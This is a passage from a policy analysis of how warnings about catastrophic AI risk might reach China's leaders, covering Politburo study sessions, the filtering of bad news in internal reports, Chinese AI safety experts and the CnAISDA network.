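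The case for Zheng is a little stronger because his session covered regulation as well as development, and the risks he had written about would have fit that subject. Xi also spoke more strongly about AI risk that day than he had in 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI consider it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session dealt with the risks of the most advanced systems.

Xi's words are weak evidence of what Zheng said. Saunders concluded from the speed of Xinhua's reports that Hu's remarks were probably ready before each session began, and Xi's longer speeches must need at least as much preparation. Staff may have taken the remarks about risk from Zheng's text, internal reports, or a ministry. Zheng may also have given a much franker warning than Xi did, which Xinhua left out because it omits everything lecturers say.

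### Sessions in 2026

On 30 January 2026, the Politburo held its 24th study session since the 2022 party congress. The subject was future industries, and Xi called for China to use its competitive advantages to make breakthroughs in them, according to CSIS, a research institute in Washington. A lecturer could have discussed AI risk at such a session, but the theme favoured faster development.

The 27th session, on 30 July 2026, was about modernising the armed forces. CSIS records that Xi emphasised political guidance and innovation. The session took place two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but if a lecture still takes about three months to prepare, the organisers must have chosen the subject well before the incident. A full session in response to the incident would probably not have been ready before October.

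### Informing leaders or announcing a position

Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes the sessions as important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks they usually "solidify and broadcast the leader's views" rather than develop new policy. The two differ over how much the lecture itself matters, but Triolo also says that Xi uses the sessions to show industry and officials what he wants, and the contributor accepts that some sessions come shortly before new action.

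The best evidence for Triolo's view comes from Hu's time in office. In August 2006, Zhang Li, who ran a research centre in the education ministry, lectured on education reform. He recalled a heated discussion about poverty in rural schools. Afterwards the government raised subsidies for poor rural students and waived tuition at some teacher-training universities, and Zhang believed his lecture had contributed. He may be right, but his ministry was responsible for these policies and could have been planning them already.

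The sessions also let leaders get to know experts. Jiang Xiaojuan lectured on the world economy in January 2003, when she was a researcher at CASS, and later became a deputy director of the State Council's research office. Wan Gang, the president of Tongji University, lectured in 2004 on China's plans for science up to 2020. He became science minister in 2007 and, as minister, briefed the Politburo again when it visited Zhongguancun. Lu doubts that one lecture could explain either appointment. Still, a scientist who earns the leaders' trust at a session may be able to advise them for years.

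The timing of the sessions supports the ChinaTalk contributor's view, since each subject already had the leaders' attention. Xi announced his concept of "comprehensive national security" in April 2014, and the Politburo studied it ten days later. The government published its national AI plan in 2017, more than a year before Gao's lecture. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that impressed researchers around the world, and Zheng lectured about three months later.

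Saunders found that the organisers paired lecturers with complementary expertise, who did not present competing views. A scientist who expected people to lose control of AI would therefore probably not debate one who thought the danger was imaginary. The Politburo would hear a single agreed account, which might omit the disagreement among specialists.

General Office staff told reporters that the sessions did far more for carrying out policy than for "raising the quality of decision-making". This is quite strong evidence, because the staff helped to organise the sessions and had every reason to praise them as a way of learning. Gore goes further and compares the sessions under Xi to a "political charade", which is harder to establish because so little is known about the discussions.

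Xi probably learns less from a lecture than his colleagues do. He approves the subject, and his speech is probably ready before the lecturer begins. Some of those colleagues are provincial party secretaries who may never have heard a scientist explain AI at length. If they understand the danger better afterwards, they may resist less when Xi asks them to restrain companies in their provinces.

A session can also make a warning official once Xi has accepted it. Senior officials study his remarks on subjects related to their work. After a session on intellectual property in November 2020, the head of the agency responsible led his staff in studying Xi's remarks. In 2021, two government bodies quoted Xi's 2019 speech on blockchain in their guidelines for the technology. Lu adds that people outside the leadership cite sessions to support their own causes, as campaigners for legal reform did under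 Hu. Chinese AI scientists can use the April 2025 session the same way, regardless of what Zheng said there.

### Influence during the drafting

Experts probably gain more influence from the months of drafting than from the lecture itself. Members of the research team deal with staff from the General Office and the Policy Research Office, who can ask basic questions that a Politburo member might not want to ask in front of Xi. These officials continue to handle papers for the leaders after the session. They probably also help write Xi's speech, so a point from the lecture could enter the speech before Xi hears the lecture.

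Scott Singer, a contributor to Webster's forum, thinks that Xi's description of AI as a public good in an April 2025 speech came from a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's contributor considers some influence plausible but notes that the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI. If drafters borrowed the phrase, they turned an argument for preventing harm into one for spreading the technology. Nobody has shown that the phrase passed through Zheng's team.

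How officials form a team also limits what its members can say. Experts competing to have their draft chosen will try to write what they think the officials want. In their published recollections, Qin, Huang and Zhang do not describe winning an argument with party staff.

Helping to write a Politburo lecture requires less prestige than giving it. Lecturers on technology are usually academicians late in their careers, but their teams need people who know the latest research. A younger AI safety specialist who would never address the Politburo could therefore draft a passage on losing control of AI, and outsiders would not learn who wrote it.

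## How unwelcome news is filtered on the way up

An official who sends bad news to Beijing risks looking foolish if it is wrong and exposing a superior to blame if it is right. Researchers have studied this problem in China mainly in cases of corruption, protests and disease. Nobody appears to have studied it for warnings about AI, but the reasons for keeping quiet are general enough to apply there too.

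### Why officials withhold bad news

Fear of punishment is the most obvious reason unwelcome news is filtered. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that writers of internal reports can face threats even when the state backs them, and that some officials go to extremes to keep bad news from their superiors. Officials in Shanxi province once bribed journalists with cash and gold ingots to hide a mine accident that had killed 38 people.

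Officials also hold back bad news to protect their careers. Pan and Chen (2018) explain in *Concealing Corruption* that leaders at each level of government decide the promotions of leaders one level below. They score these subordinates on many targets, and an official who misses a "veto" target, such as keeping social order, may lose his promotion however well he does on the others. Each official therefore wants to know about his subordinates' failures and to hide his own from his superiors. The mayor of a city with a large AI company would want his staff to tell him about a dangerous accident at the company, but he would probably prefer that the provincial government did not hear of it.

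Subordinates also guess what a leader wants to read. An adviser who has noticed that Xi wants faster progress in AI may cut a paragraph on its dangers without being asked. Xi might have found the paragraph useful, but he would not know to ask for it.

Censorship limits the material available to even honest writers of internal reports. *Dual Identity and Multiple Tasks* (Xu and Wang, 2018) describes how the party's news media have extended their internal reporting to monitoring opinion online. Some bulletins now consist largely of social media posts, but censors remove many posts before anyone can collect them. Local newspapers are also an incomplete source. *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship* (Zhuang, 2022) found that they played down corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, even though readers were more interested in those scandals, and did so more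 when the official had good connections.

This filtering is not unique to the Communist Party. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024) studies the confidential memorials that senior local officials sent to Qing emperors about natural disasters. It describes reporting as a strategic choice, in which officials had to consider both the risk of retaliation and what they could gain by colluding with the people they might expose.

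### What journalists and academics said in 2022

A dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists told the Associated Press for a 2022 investigation that Xi's concentration of power had made it risky to question the party line even in a confidential report. According to a close associate, one Xinhua journalist whose internal reports had helped bring down a senior executive of a state company could no longer publish, though Xinhua used to have the power to protect him.

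The clearest example of self-censorship concerned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A Chinese expert wrote an internal report suggesting that the foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart. The call took place about a week later, and colleagues congratulated the expert in a group chat. One of them then proposed that he recommend a call between Xi and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The expert replied that such a report would be the last he could ever write, according to an academic who recounted the exchange.

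The expert evidently thought he could influence what a minister did but not what Xi did. An AI scientist might similarly recommend a new testing standard to a ministry but say nothing about whether Xi's overall approach to AI was too risky. The expert may have been too cautious, since Xi did call Zelenskyy in April 2023, although it is unclear whether any internal report had suggested it.

A dozen interviews cannot establish how common such caution is. Several interviewees would not give their names, and some of the stories are second-hand. People who agree to speak to a foreign news agency may also be more frustrated than their colleagues. The agency could not show that reports had become less frank under Xi, because its evidence from earlier years was mostly people's recollections. It acknowledged that the effect on decisions was unclear. Xi has told Xinhua's staff that internal reports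 are "very important" and that he has paid attention to them throughout his career.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were talking about an unexplained pneumonia. According to ABC News' *Toxic*, one of them sent a sample from a sick market vendor for genetic sequencing on 24 December, and it turned out to contain the new coronavirus. Notices about the disease from the city's health authorities soon leaked online.

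In her public articles on the outbreak, Xinhua journalist Liao Jun assured readers that the disease did not spread from person to person and reported the arrest of eight "rumormongers" for spreading false information. In a confidential report, she alerted senior officials in Beijing to the leaked notices and to a mysterious, dangerous disease. The Associated Press described both sets of reports but did not date the confidential one, so it is unclear how early she warned officials.

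The eight "rumormongers" were doctors who had warned each other in online chats. National television broadcast news of their punishment on 2 January 2020. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, called it "intimidation of an entire profession" in the Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020).

The punishment probably also harmed confidential reporting. A journalist who writes for the leadership can only pass on what people tell her, and doctors in Wuhan now had good reason to say less. By publicising the arrests, Liao may have made it harder for herself and her colleagues to find out how far the virus had spread.

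Yang thinks her internal reports lulled officials into believing the outbreak was under control, instead of prompting faster action. The reports could have had this effect even if they also raised an alarm. A report can describe a dangerous new disease and add that the local authorities are dealing with it, and a busy reader may remember only the reassurance. The same could happen with a report on an AI accident that quoted the company's promise to fix the problem.

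Xi had heard about the outbreak by 7 January 2020, according to his own account. In a speech that the party journal *Qiushi* published that February, he said he had given instructions on it at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. Xinhua's report on the meeting did not mention the disease. The party has not published the instructions, so outsiders cannot tell from them how serious Xi thought the outbreak was.

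In early January, news of further cases was not reaching the national authorities properly. The 2020 investigation could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. On 13 January a case appeared in Thailand, the first outside China, and leaders in Beijing began to recognise that they might face a pandemic. They secretly ordered preparations while playing down the danger in public. The China Project's *China's COVID-19 response* notes that the government first said publicly on 20 January that the virus spread between people. Thousands of people were probably infected in the six days before that, according to the Associated Press.

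Leaders therefore knew about the disease fairly early but not how far it had spread, which they could have learned with better reporting from Wuhan. By mid-January, however, they knew enough to prepare for a pandemic and chose not to tell the public, so better reporting would not have helped the public from then on.

The news that changed their minds came from a foreign country, where Wuhan's officials could not suppress it. A serious AI accident abroad could have the same effect. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 became public within days, and no Chinese company or city had a reason to hide it.

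The authorities later tightened control of research on the virus. On 24 February 2020, a laboratory at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention introduced new approval procedures for scientific papers, citing "important instructions" from Xi, according to Firstpost. The Associated Press found that feuding among officials and fear of blame had ended meaningful efforts to trace the virus's origins almost as soon as they began. After that, even a leader who wanted a frank internal report on the origins would have had little research to draw on.

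### Hu Wei's essay on Ukraine

Hu Wei, a government adviser, bypassed the internal channels by publishing. On 5 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote *Possible Outcomes of the Russo-Ukrainian War and China’s Choice*, which criticised the war and urged China to distance itself from Russia. He sent it to the Chinese edition of the US-China Perception Monitor, a website connected with the Carter Center in the United States. More than 100,000 people viewed it online, and censors blocked it within hours.

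Hu published openly because he worried that his bosses would not approve an internal report, according to Zhao Tong, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He reasoned that senior officials might notice the essay even if censors removed it. This explanation is second-hand, and Hu may have had other motives, such as wanting to influence the public.

Chinese leaders may well have seen the essay, since it attracted so much attention, but if so, it didn't persuade them. Hart writes in *Chinese Assessments of the War in Ukraine, 2 Years on* that Beijing "roundly rejected" the essay's recommendation. An internal report that got through every office might also have failed, because Xi had declared a "no limits" partnership with Russia only a month before Hu wrote.

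Hu does not seem to have been silenced for publishing his article. A year later the same website carried *Reflections on the First Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, evidently by him, in which he called his first article controversial and suggested that events had largely proved it right. An AI scientist could publish a warning with less danger than Hu faced, as long as the warning did not oppose a policy so closely tied to Xi.

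### What one prefecture left out

Outsiders can rarely compare what officials knew with what they reported. Pan and Chen could because, in December 2014, somebody leaked the emails of a prefecture's propaganda department in south-central China. A prefecture is the level of government between a province and its counties. Pan and Chen do not name the prefecture, but the date and type of office match the Jiujiang leak that Dimitrov used, so both studies may rely on the same leak.

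The department's staff collected online complaints and described them in regular reports, some of which they sent to the province and some of which they kept within the prefecture. Between January and November 2014, they recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them (42 percent) to the province. They sent only 17 of the 78 that accused the prefecture's own government of wrongdoing, which is 22 percent, although the article gives the figure as 31 percent.

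The staff were more willing to report on the counties below them, but they protected counties with close ties to the prefecture's leaders more than others. They forwarded 38 percent of the accusations against counties that several of these leaders came from or had worked in, compared with half of those against counties without close ties.

Staff were about 21 percentage points less likely to report a complaint upward if it accused the prefecture, even after Pan and Chen accounted for several innocent explanations, including whether the complaint was minor, whether it came from personal experience, and whether the province needed to act on it. Staff were also less likely to report problems that affected many people than those affecting one person or household, which would be strange if they were choosing the most important complaints.

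The prefecture's officials passed on real complaints and held others back, so they rarely had to falsify anything. Most of the complaints they held back stayed online, because the prefecture could censor only the websites it ran. A department that reports regularly but selectively still technically meets its duties, so its superiors would find it hard to punish.

The study covers only one prefecture and the reports it sent up one level, to the province. The staff may have told the province more by telephone or in person. Pan and Chen reply that other channels should have made concealment riskier, so finding it anyway is stronger evidence. They also checked 54 randomly chosen prefectures and found the same career incentives in 45. None of this shows how the General Office treats a scientist's paper, since its staff have different superiors to please.

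The central government knows that unwelcome news is filtered on its way up. It makes surprise visits to local governments and has created mobile apps that let people report corruption directly to Beijing. It could give engineers at AI companies a similar way to report accidents, but the engineers would have to trust the government not to expose them to their employers.

### Information in other communist states

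Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks communist leaders are better informed than most people assume. He told Marquis (2023), in *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, that his research begins with the "dictator's dilemma", the idea that rulers who cannot tell how unhappy people are will use too much force and make too few concessions, until a revolt surprises them. If that always happened, dictatorships should be short-lived, but single-party communist states have outlasted every other kind. Dimitrov concludes that they partly solved the problem by using the party's own network, the secret police and the internal news media.

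Dimitrov compared China with Bulgaria, where he could study communist rule from beginning to end. He distinguishes between information that a government extracts and information that people volunteer. People who know that the police are watching may hide their opinions, but a worker who complains about unpaid wages usually means it. He found that officials in both countries wanted to receive complaints. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), his interviewer brings up a story from his book about a regional administrator in Bulgaria who noticed very few complaints and remarked that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it. Bulgarian officials were equally suspicious of surveys in which more than 90 percent of people supported official policy.

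Leaders who think this way would not take silence about AI accidents as proof of safety. By the same reasoning, China's falling rate of petitions to the authorities is a problem. Dimitrov found that the rate keeps falling even though people can now submit petitions online, and he attributes this to officials' failure to respond. Experts whose reports never get an answer might also stop writing them.

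Dimitrov also thinks China's leaders already knew their strict COVID-19 controls were unpopular before people protested in late 2022, and that the protests gave them a pretext to end the controls. He similarly argues that communist governments in Eastern Europe fell because they could not act on what they knew.

Dimitrov has less evidence for Xi's years in power. In July 2024 the newspaper *Beijing News* revealed that tankers were alternating between fuel and cooking oil without being cleaned in between. Dimitrov strongly suspects that internal reports described the practice months or even years earlier, but he cannot check this until somebody releases them.

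His optimism and the complaints of the people interviewed in 2022 can largely be reconciled, because they concern different kinds of information. Dimitrov mostly studies news of public discontent, which leaders need to stay in power and can often blame on local officials. The expert who would not mention a call to Zelenskyy was considering advice on Xi's own decision. A report that a provincial company had lost control of an AI system would resemble the news Dimitrov studies, but a report that national policy was making such accidents more likely would be closer to advice on Xi's own decisions.

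### An example with invented figures

Suppose a warning about AI has to get past four people: the author's director, an editor at the institute, an official in the General Office and the leader's secretary. If each forwards an unwelcome warning half the time, it has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, chance of arriving. If each forwards it 90 percent of the time, the chance is about 66 percent. Each person may feel he is being fairly open, but small reductions in openness at every step can together make the warning much less likely to arrive.

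Suppose the leader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular danger is real. For simplicity, assume that experts always send a warning when the danger is real and never send a false alarm. If the leader hears nothing, how worried should he still be?

In 10,000 hypothetical situations like this, the danger is real in 1,000. If each gate forwards half the warnings it receives, about 938 of those 1,000 warnings never reach the leader. He also hears nothing in the 9,000 situations without danger, so the danger is real in 938 of the 9,938 cases where he hears nothing, or 9.4 percent. That is only slightly below the 10 percent across all the situations, so he learns almost nothing from the silence. If he wrongly believes that each gate forwards 90 percent of warnings, he will calculate 344 out of 9,344, or 3.7 percent, and feel much safer than he should.

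| Chance that each gate forwards the warning | Arrival by one channel | Arrival by at least one of five independent channels | Correct estimate of the danger after silence from one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 percent | 28 percent | 9.4 percent |
| 70 percent | 24 percent | 75 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 66 percent | 99.5 percent | 3.7 percent |

Extra channels help a great deal if they are independent. If each gate forwards a warning half the time, using five independent channels instead of one raises the chance that the warning reaches the leader from about 6 percent to about 28 percent. In practice, the same political pressure affects an academy, a ministry's think tank and Xinhua at once. Suppose the subject is acceptable only one year in ten, and that each channel delivers the warning 62.5 percent of the time in that year and never in the other nine. A single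 channel still succeeds about 6 percent of the time on average, but five together succeed only about 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent if they were independent.

The assumption about false alarms is generous to experts. If they also sent warnings in a fifth of the cases where there was no danger, and true and false warnings were equally likely to pass each gate, a leader who received a warning should put the probability of danger at about 36 percent. He could reasonably ask for more evidence before acting.

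### Why a warning about AI might get through

AI risk may be much easier to report upward than these cases suggest. Chinese scholars discuss it openly, state institutes publish reports on it, and Xi himself has called for AI to stay under human control. A subordinate trying to guess what Xi wants to read could now decide to include the dangers. Open discussion could also help leaders and their staff find a warning that an editor has rejected, although the prefecture Pan and Chen studied withheld complaints from its superiors even when anyone could read them online.

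The internal reporting system also exists partly to bring leaders bad news. Rulers who distrust their officials have a strong interest in hearing what those officials would rather hide. The South China Morning Post's *How China’s leaders stay in touch with reality* describes the system's purpose as providing "unvarnished truths" and cites the precedent of the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735 and is said to have relied heavily on spies who reported directly to him.

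A warning may be welcome if it supports tighter party control. If it recommends licensing powerful models or putting party officials inside AI companies, acting on it would give the authorities more power and some ministry more staff. That ministry would have a reason to forward the warning and perhaps to make it sound more urgent. Mao's complaint that Xinhua had exaggerated the unrest at Beijing University suggests that alarming news can travel quickly when it concerns a threat to the party.

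This makes officials less likely to stop every warning about AI and more likely to pass on a convenient version. Suppose an expert writes that criminals could misuse a Chinese model, that its developer cannot reliably test what it can do, and that the government should delay the next version. An editor could keep the passage about criminals, add a recommendation for stricter supervision of users, and cut the rest. Xi would then read an accurate warning about AI without learning that the expert wanted a delay.

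## Chinese experts who warn of catastrophic AI risk, and their access to leaders

Some of China's best-known AI experts say openly that AI could destroy humanity, so a leader's staff could learn of the danger by watching a conference video. It is much harder to establish whether any of these experts has told Xi this privately. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have had documented contact with top leaders, but published accounts suggest that the contact concerned other subjects. Fu Ying, Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen hold or have held influential positions, but there is no public evidence that any of them has discussed AI with Xi.

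### Andrew Yao and the letter from Xi

Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and heads Tsinghua University's AI college. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that scientists had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than humans. He concluded that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). That month he called AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024).

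At a closed meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, Yao described the danger in more detail. He named three main risks from the most advanced AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people will think less for themselves. He also presented his team's work on safety tests, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

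Xi's letter to Yao became public on 12 June 2024. Yao had written first, describing his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and promising to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". In his reply, Xi praised Yao's dedication and asked him to keep training talented people, bring disciplines together and help China become self-reliant in technology. This account comes from Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), which reports no mention of AI risk in either letter. Yao responded that he felt "greatly inspired" and would do more to nurture talent (Zhao, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*, 2024).

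The exchange between Xi and Yao looks more like a public honour for a scientist who had returned from the United States than a request for advice. The Economist presented the letter as praise for Yao's work on AI, in a passage on what Xi thinks about the technology's dangers. That reads too much into the letter, since AI appears in Xinhua's report only in the name of Yao's college.

Still, Xi's reply shows that at least one letter from Yao got past the secretaries. As an academician, Yao could write again about loss of control, and he may already have done so. Yao gave his speech about humans being eliminated about three weeks after Xi's reply, so Xi's praise may also have made it safer for him to speak openly. But Yao had signed an international warning about AI in October 2023, so he was willing to take some risk even before Xi's letter.

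### Xue Lan's lectures and advisory posts

Xue is a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua who has lectured to the Politburo three times. In 2003 he was one of three lecturers at the session that covered SARS. In 2011 he spoke about emerging industries alongside Feng Fei of the Development Research Center. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning ministry, organised that session and gave his team materials and guidance, according to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management in *Prof. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University lectures twice at the study sessions* (2011).

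Xue's third lecture, on 29 November 2019, was about managing emergencies. According to the Tsinghua SDG Institute, Xue made suggestions, and Xi called for China to learn from how other countries deal with disasters and accidents. This is the closest of the three subjects to catastrophic AI risk, though no published account says that Xue mentioned AI. The lecture also shows how little a lecture can achieve by itself, since the failures in reporting the Wuhan outbreak began about a month later.

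Xue's standing positions may matter more than the lectures. He is a counsellor of the State Council, according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021 a science ministry advisory body that he chaired published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. This is good evidence that experts can get such a demand into an official text. Xi used very similar words in July 2026, but this does not show that he took them from Xue.

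Xue has warned about catastrophic risk both in China and abroad. In May 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in the journal *Science* that described a possible "irreversible loss of human control" over AI. On 29 April 2026 he and another Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, took part online in a public discussion of existential risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders had organised in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reports that Xue called the international response to AI's dangers "not very effective".

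Three months later, Xue gave an interview to People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy. He called loss of control the most worrying kind of risk and said it had already begun to appear. He was especially concerned that AI might start improving itself without human engineers, "a stage that must be avoided". He described this danger when the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, but he did not say yes or no.

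In the same interview, Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that no other country was as active in guiding AI. He did not criticise any Chinese company. The praise may be sincere, but it also made the warning much easier for the party's newspaper to print.

His other work that month put more emphasis on adoption. In a speech translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he said that outside a few sectors AI had produced "much anticipation but little tangible progress". He considered China's central task to be building the institutions, data systems and skills that would let people use AI widely. Xue can consistently want both wide use and strict control, but an official who read only the speech would conclude that China's main problem was slow adoption.

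### Four experts without documented access to Xi

Fu Ying's main advantage is her diplomatic career. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and control. In February 2025 she wrote in the South China Morning Post about possible dangers from future systems and urged the major powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who fears that releasing very powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Her argument was technical, but it also defended a national strength, because Chinese companies publish many of the world's leading open-source models.

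The evidence is thinnest for Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. In August 2024, The Economist named him among those who think AI may threaten the human race. He was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio led.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote hopefully in 2015 about a "superbrain" that would surpass humans, but admitted that it was unclear whether people would meet "angels or devils". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing down work on AI, and compared this to building stronger shields instead of blunting a spear. He has also called for as much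 investment in dealing with risks as in development, but Logogram notes that BAAI has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute. He talks less about extinction than about the gap between what AI can do and what researchers can make safe. He argues that the two should advance together, and calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. In July 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these as a significant advance on earlier Chinese work, which had limited coverage of weapons of mass destruction and deception by AI systems.

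Huang and Zhou can both report through the ministries and city governments that support their institutes. Leaders who want China to build better AI already have reason to consult them. But their institutes also need money and computing power to develop AI models, so the two might find it awkward to recommend strict limits.

Logogram finds it unlikely that the scientists it examines meant their warnings for foreigners, because most of them were speaking in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no publicity abroad. But it finds it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers.

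### How CnAISDA came about

The experts' clearest joint success is CnAISDA, and the idea for it came largely from abroad. In November 2023 China attended an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British and American governments announced the first state institutes for AI safety. Singer and his co-authors, who drew on dozens of interviews, write that a small group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want one for China.

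At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the physicist Max Tegmark, who works in the United States, had commented on it. The same month Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Zeng had warned the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Some took the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 as a sign that top leaders might support an institute.

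Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's official institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name, but months passed without an announcement.

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation to the summit as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, so the experts very likely had official approval to launch the network there. Fu Ying said the network had government support, and an NDRC official later confirmed this publicly.

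The founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent economic development and balance the members who worry about safety. The government also avoided choosing a winner among rival institutions by including so many of them.

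The experts had asked for an institute and got a network, CnAISDA, about eight months later. This is one of the few cases in which their advice may have led to a visible decision. However, Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly so that China could take part in international discussions. Other countries' institutes had begun testing models together without China. As with the Antarctic station 40 years earlier, experts could offer leaders a way for China to join international discussions in which it had no part.

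### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and may also advise the government. It does not appear to test models itself, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do separately. It has no known power to make a company change or delay a product. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

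The network's founding document, part of which Singer and colleagues reprint, is bolder than these resources suggest. In it, the network asks scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on when a system becomes dangerous enough to justify warning of a possible catastrophe or a threat to human survival. The network's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

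CnAISDA held well-attended panels on global governance at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Chinese companies also repeated and slightly expanded, under CnAISDA's name, some safety commitments that 17 of them had made in December 2024. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second.

A year later, CnAISDA organised the closed meeting in Shanghai where Yao spoke. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to test advanced AI and whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. In its account of the meeting, the network still described itself as a platform for dialogue and cooperation. Its activities had become more technical since the launch, but there was no sign that it had gained any authority inside China.

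By then a bigger organisation had overshadowed CnAISDA. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi gave the keynote speech at the conference the next day and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries. WAICO's members are governments, it has Xi's personal support, and much of its appeal lies in spreading AI to poorer countries. It gives Chinese diplomats a more prestigious platform than CnAISDA, which might still handle technical discussions of safety.

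CnAISDA probably helps the experts mainly by giving them standing. A scientist who writes to a ministry as a member of a government-backed network sounds less like a lone alarmist. It is unclear whether the network has a regular channel to the General Office or has ever sent a report to top leaders.

### Officials, companies and scholars who want faster progress

In August 2024 The Economist divided the Chinese elite into "doomers", who feared that AI could endanger humanity, and "accelerationists", who stressed its benefits. The accelerationists included Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence. He had compared AI's importance to that of Mao's nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. Yin Hejun, the science minister, had used an old party slogan to argue that development was China's greatest source of security.

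These officials argue that if China falls behind, foreign companies will control the most powerful systems and China will have little influence over how they are used. Many leaders would find this persuasive. The Economist reported that most security officials considered falling behind the United States a greater danger than AI itself. Economic planners also wanted faster development, while the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans. These disagreements helped push a planned national AI law off the government's agenda that year.

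Observers disagreed about the Third Plenum of July 2024. The Economist described its passage on AI as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took fears about the technology seriously. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) described the same meeting as an effort by a frustrated Xi to speed up technological progress. Both descriptions may be accurate, since one passage of a long document can call for oversight while the rest calls for growth.

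The Economist also reported that AI risk became a subject of study sessions for party leaders soon after an international panel met in Beijing in March 2024. These were probably not Politburo sessions, because the Politburo's two lectures on AI, by Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, took place in 2018 and 2025. A state funding body had also started to offer grants for research on aligning AI with human values. This is better evidence of influence, although such grants create work for scientists without restricting any company.

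The balance shifted toward development in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. In the following weeks, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended meetings with the premier, Li Qiang, and with Xi. No scientist known for warning about AI has had a publicly reported meeting of this kind. Other companies are also close to the government. Z.ai, founded by a Tsinghua professor, has "deep connections" with it, according to *Technological trade-offs* (2026).

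Companies can sign safety commitments and then do little about them, rather than oppose safety openly. By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed a set of international commitments launched at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Foreign companies' record was also patchy.

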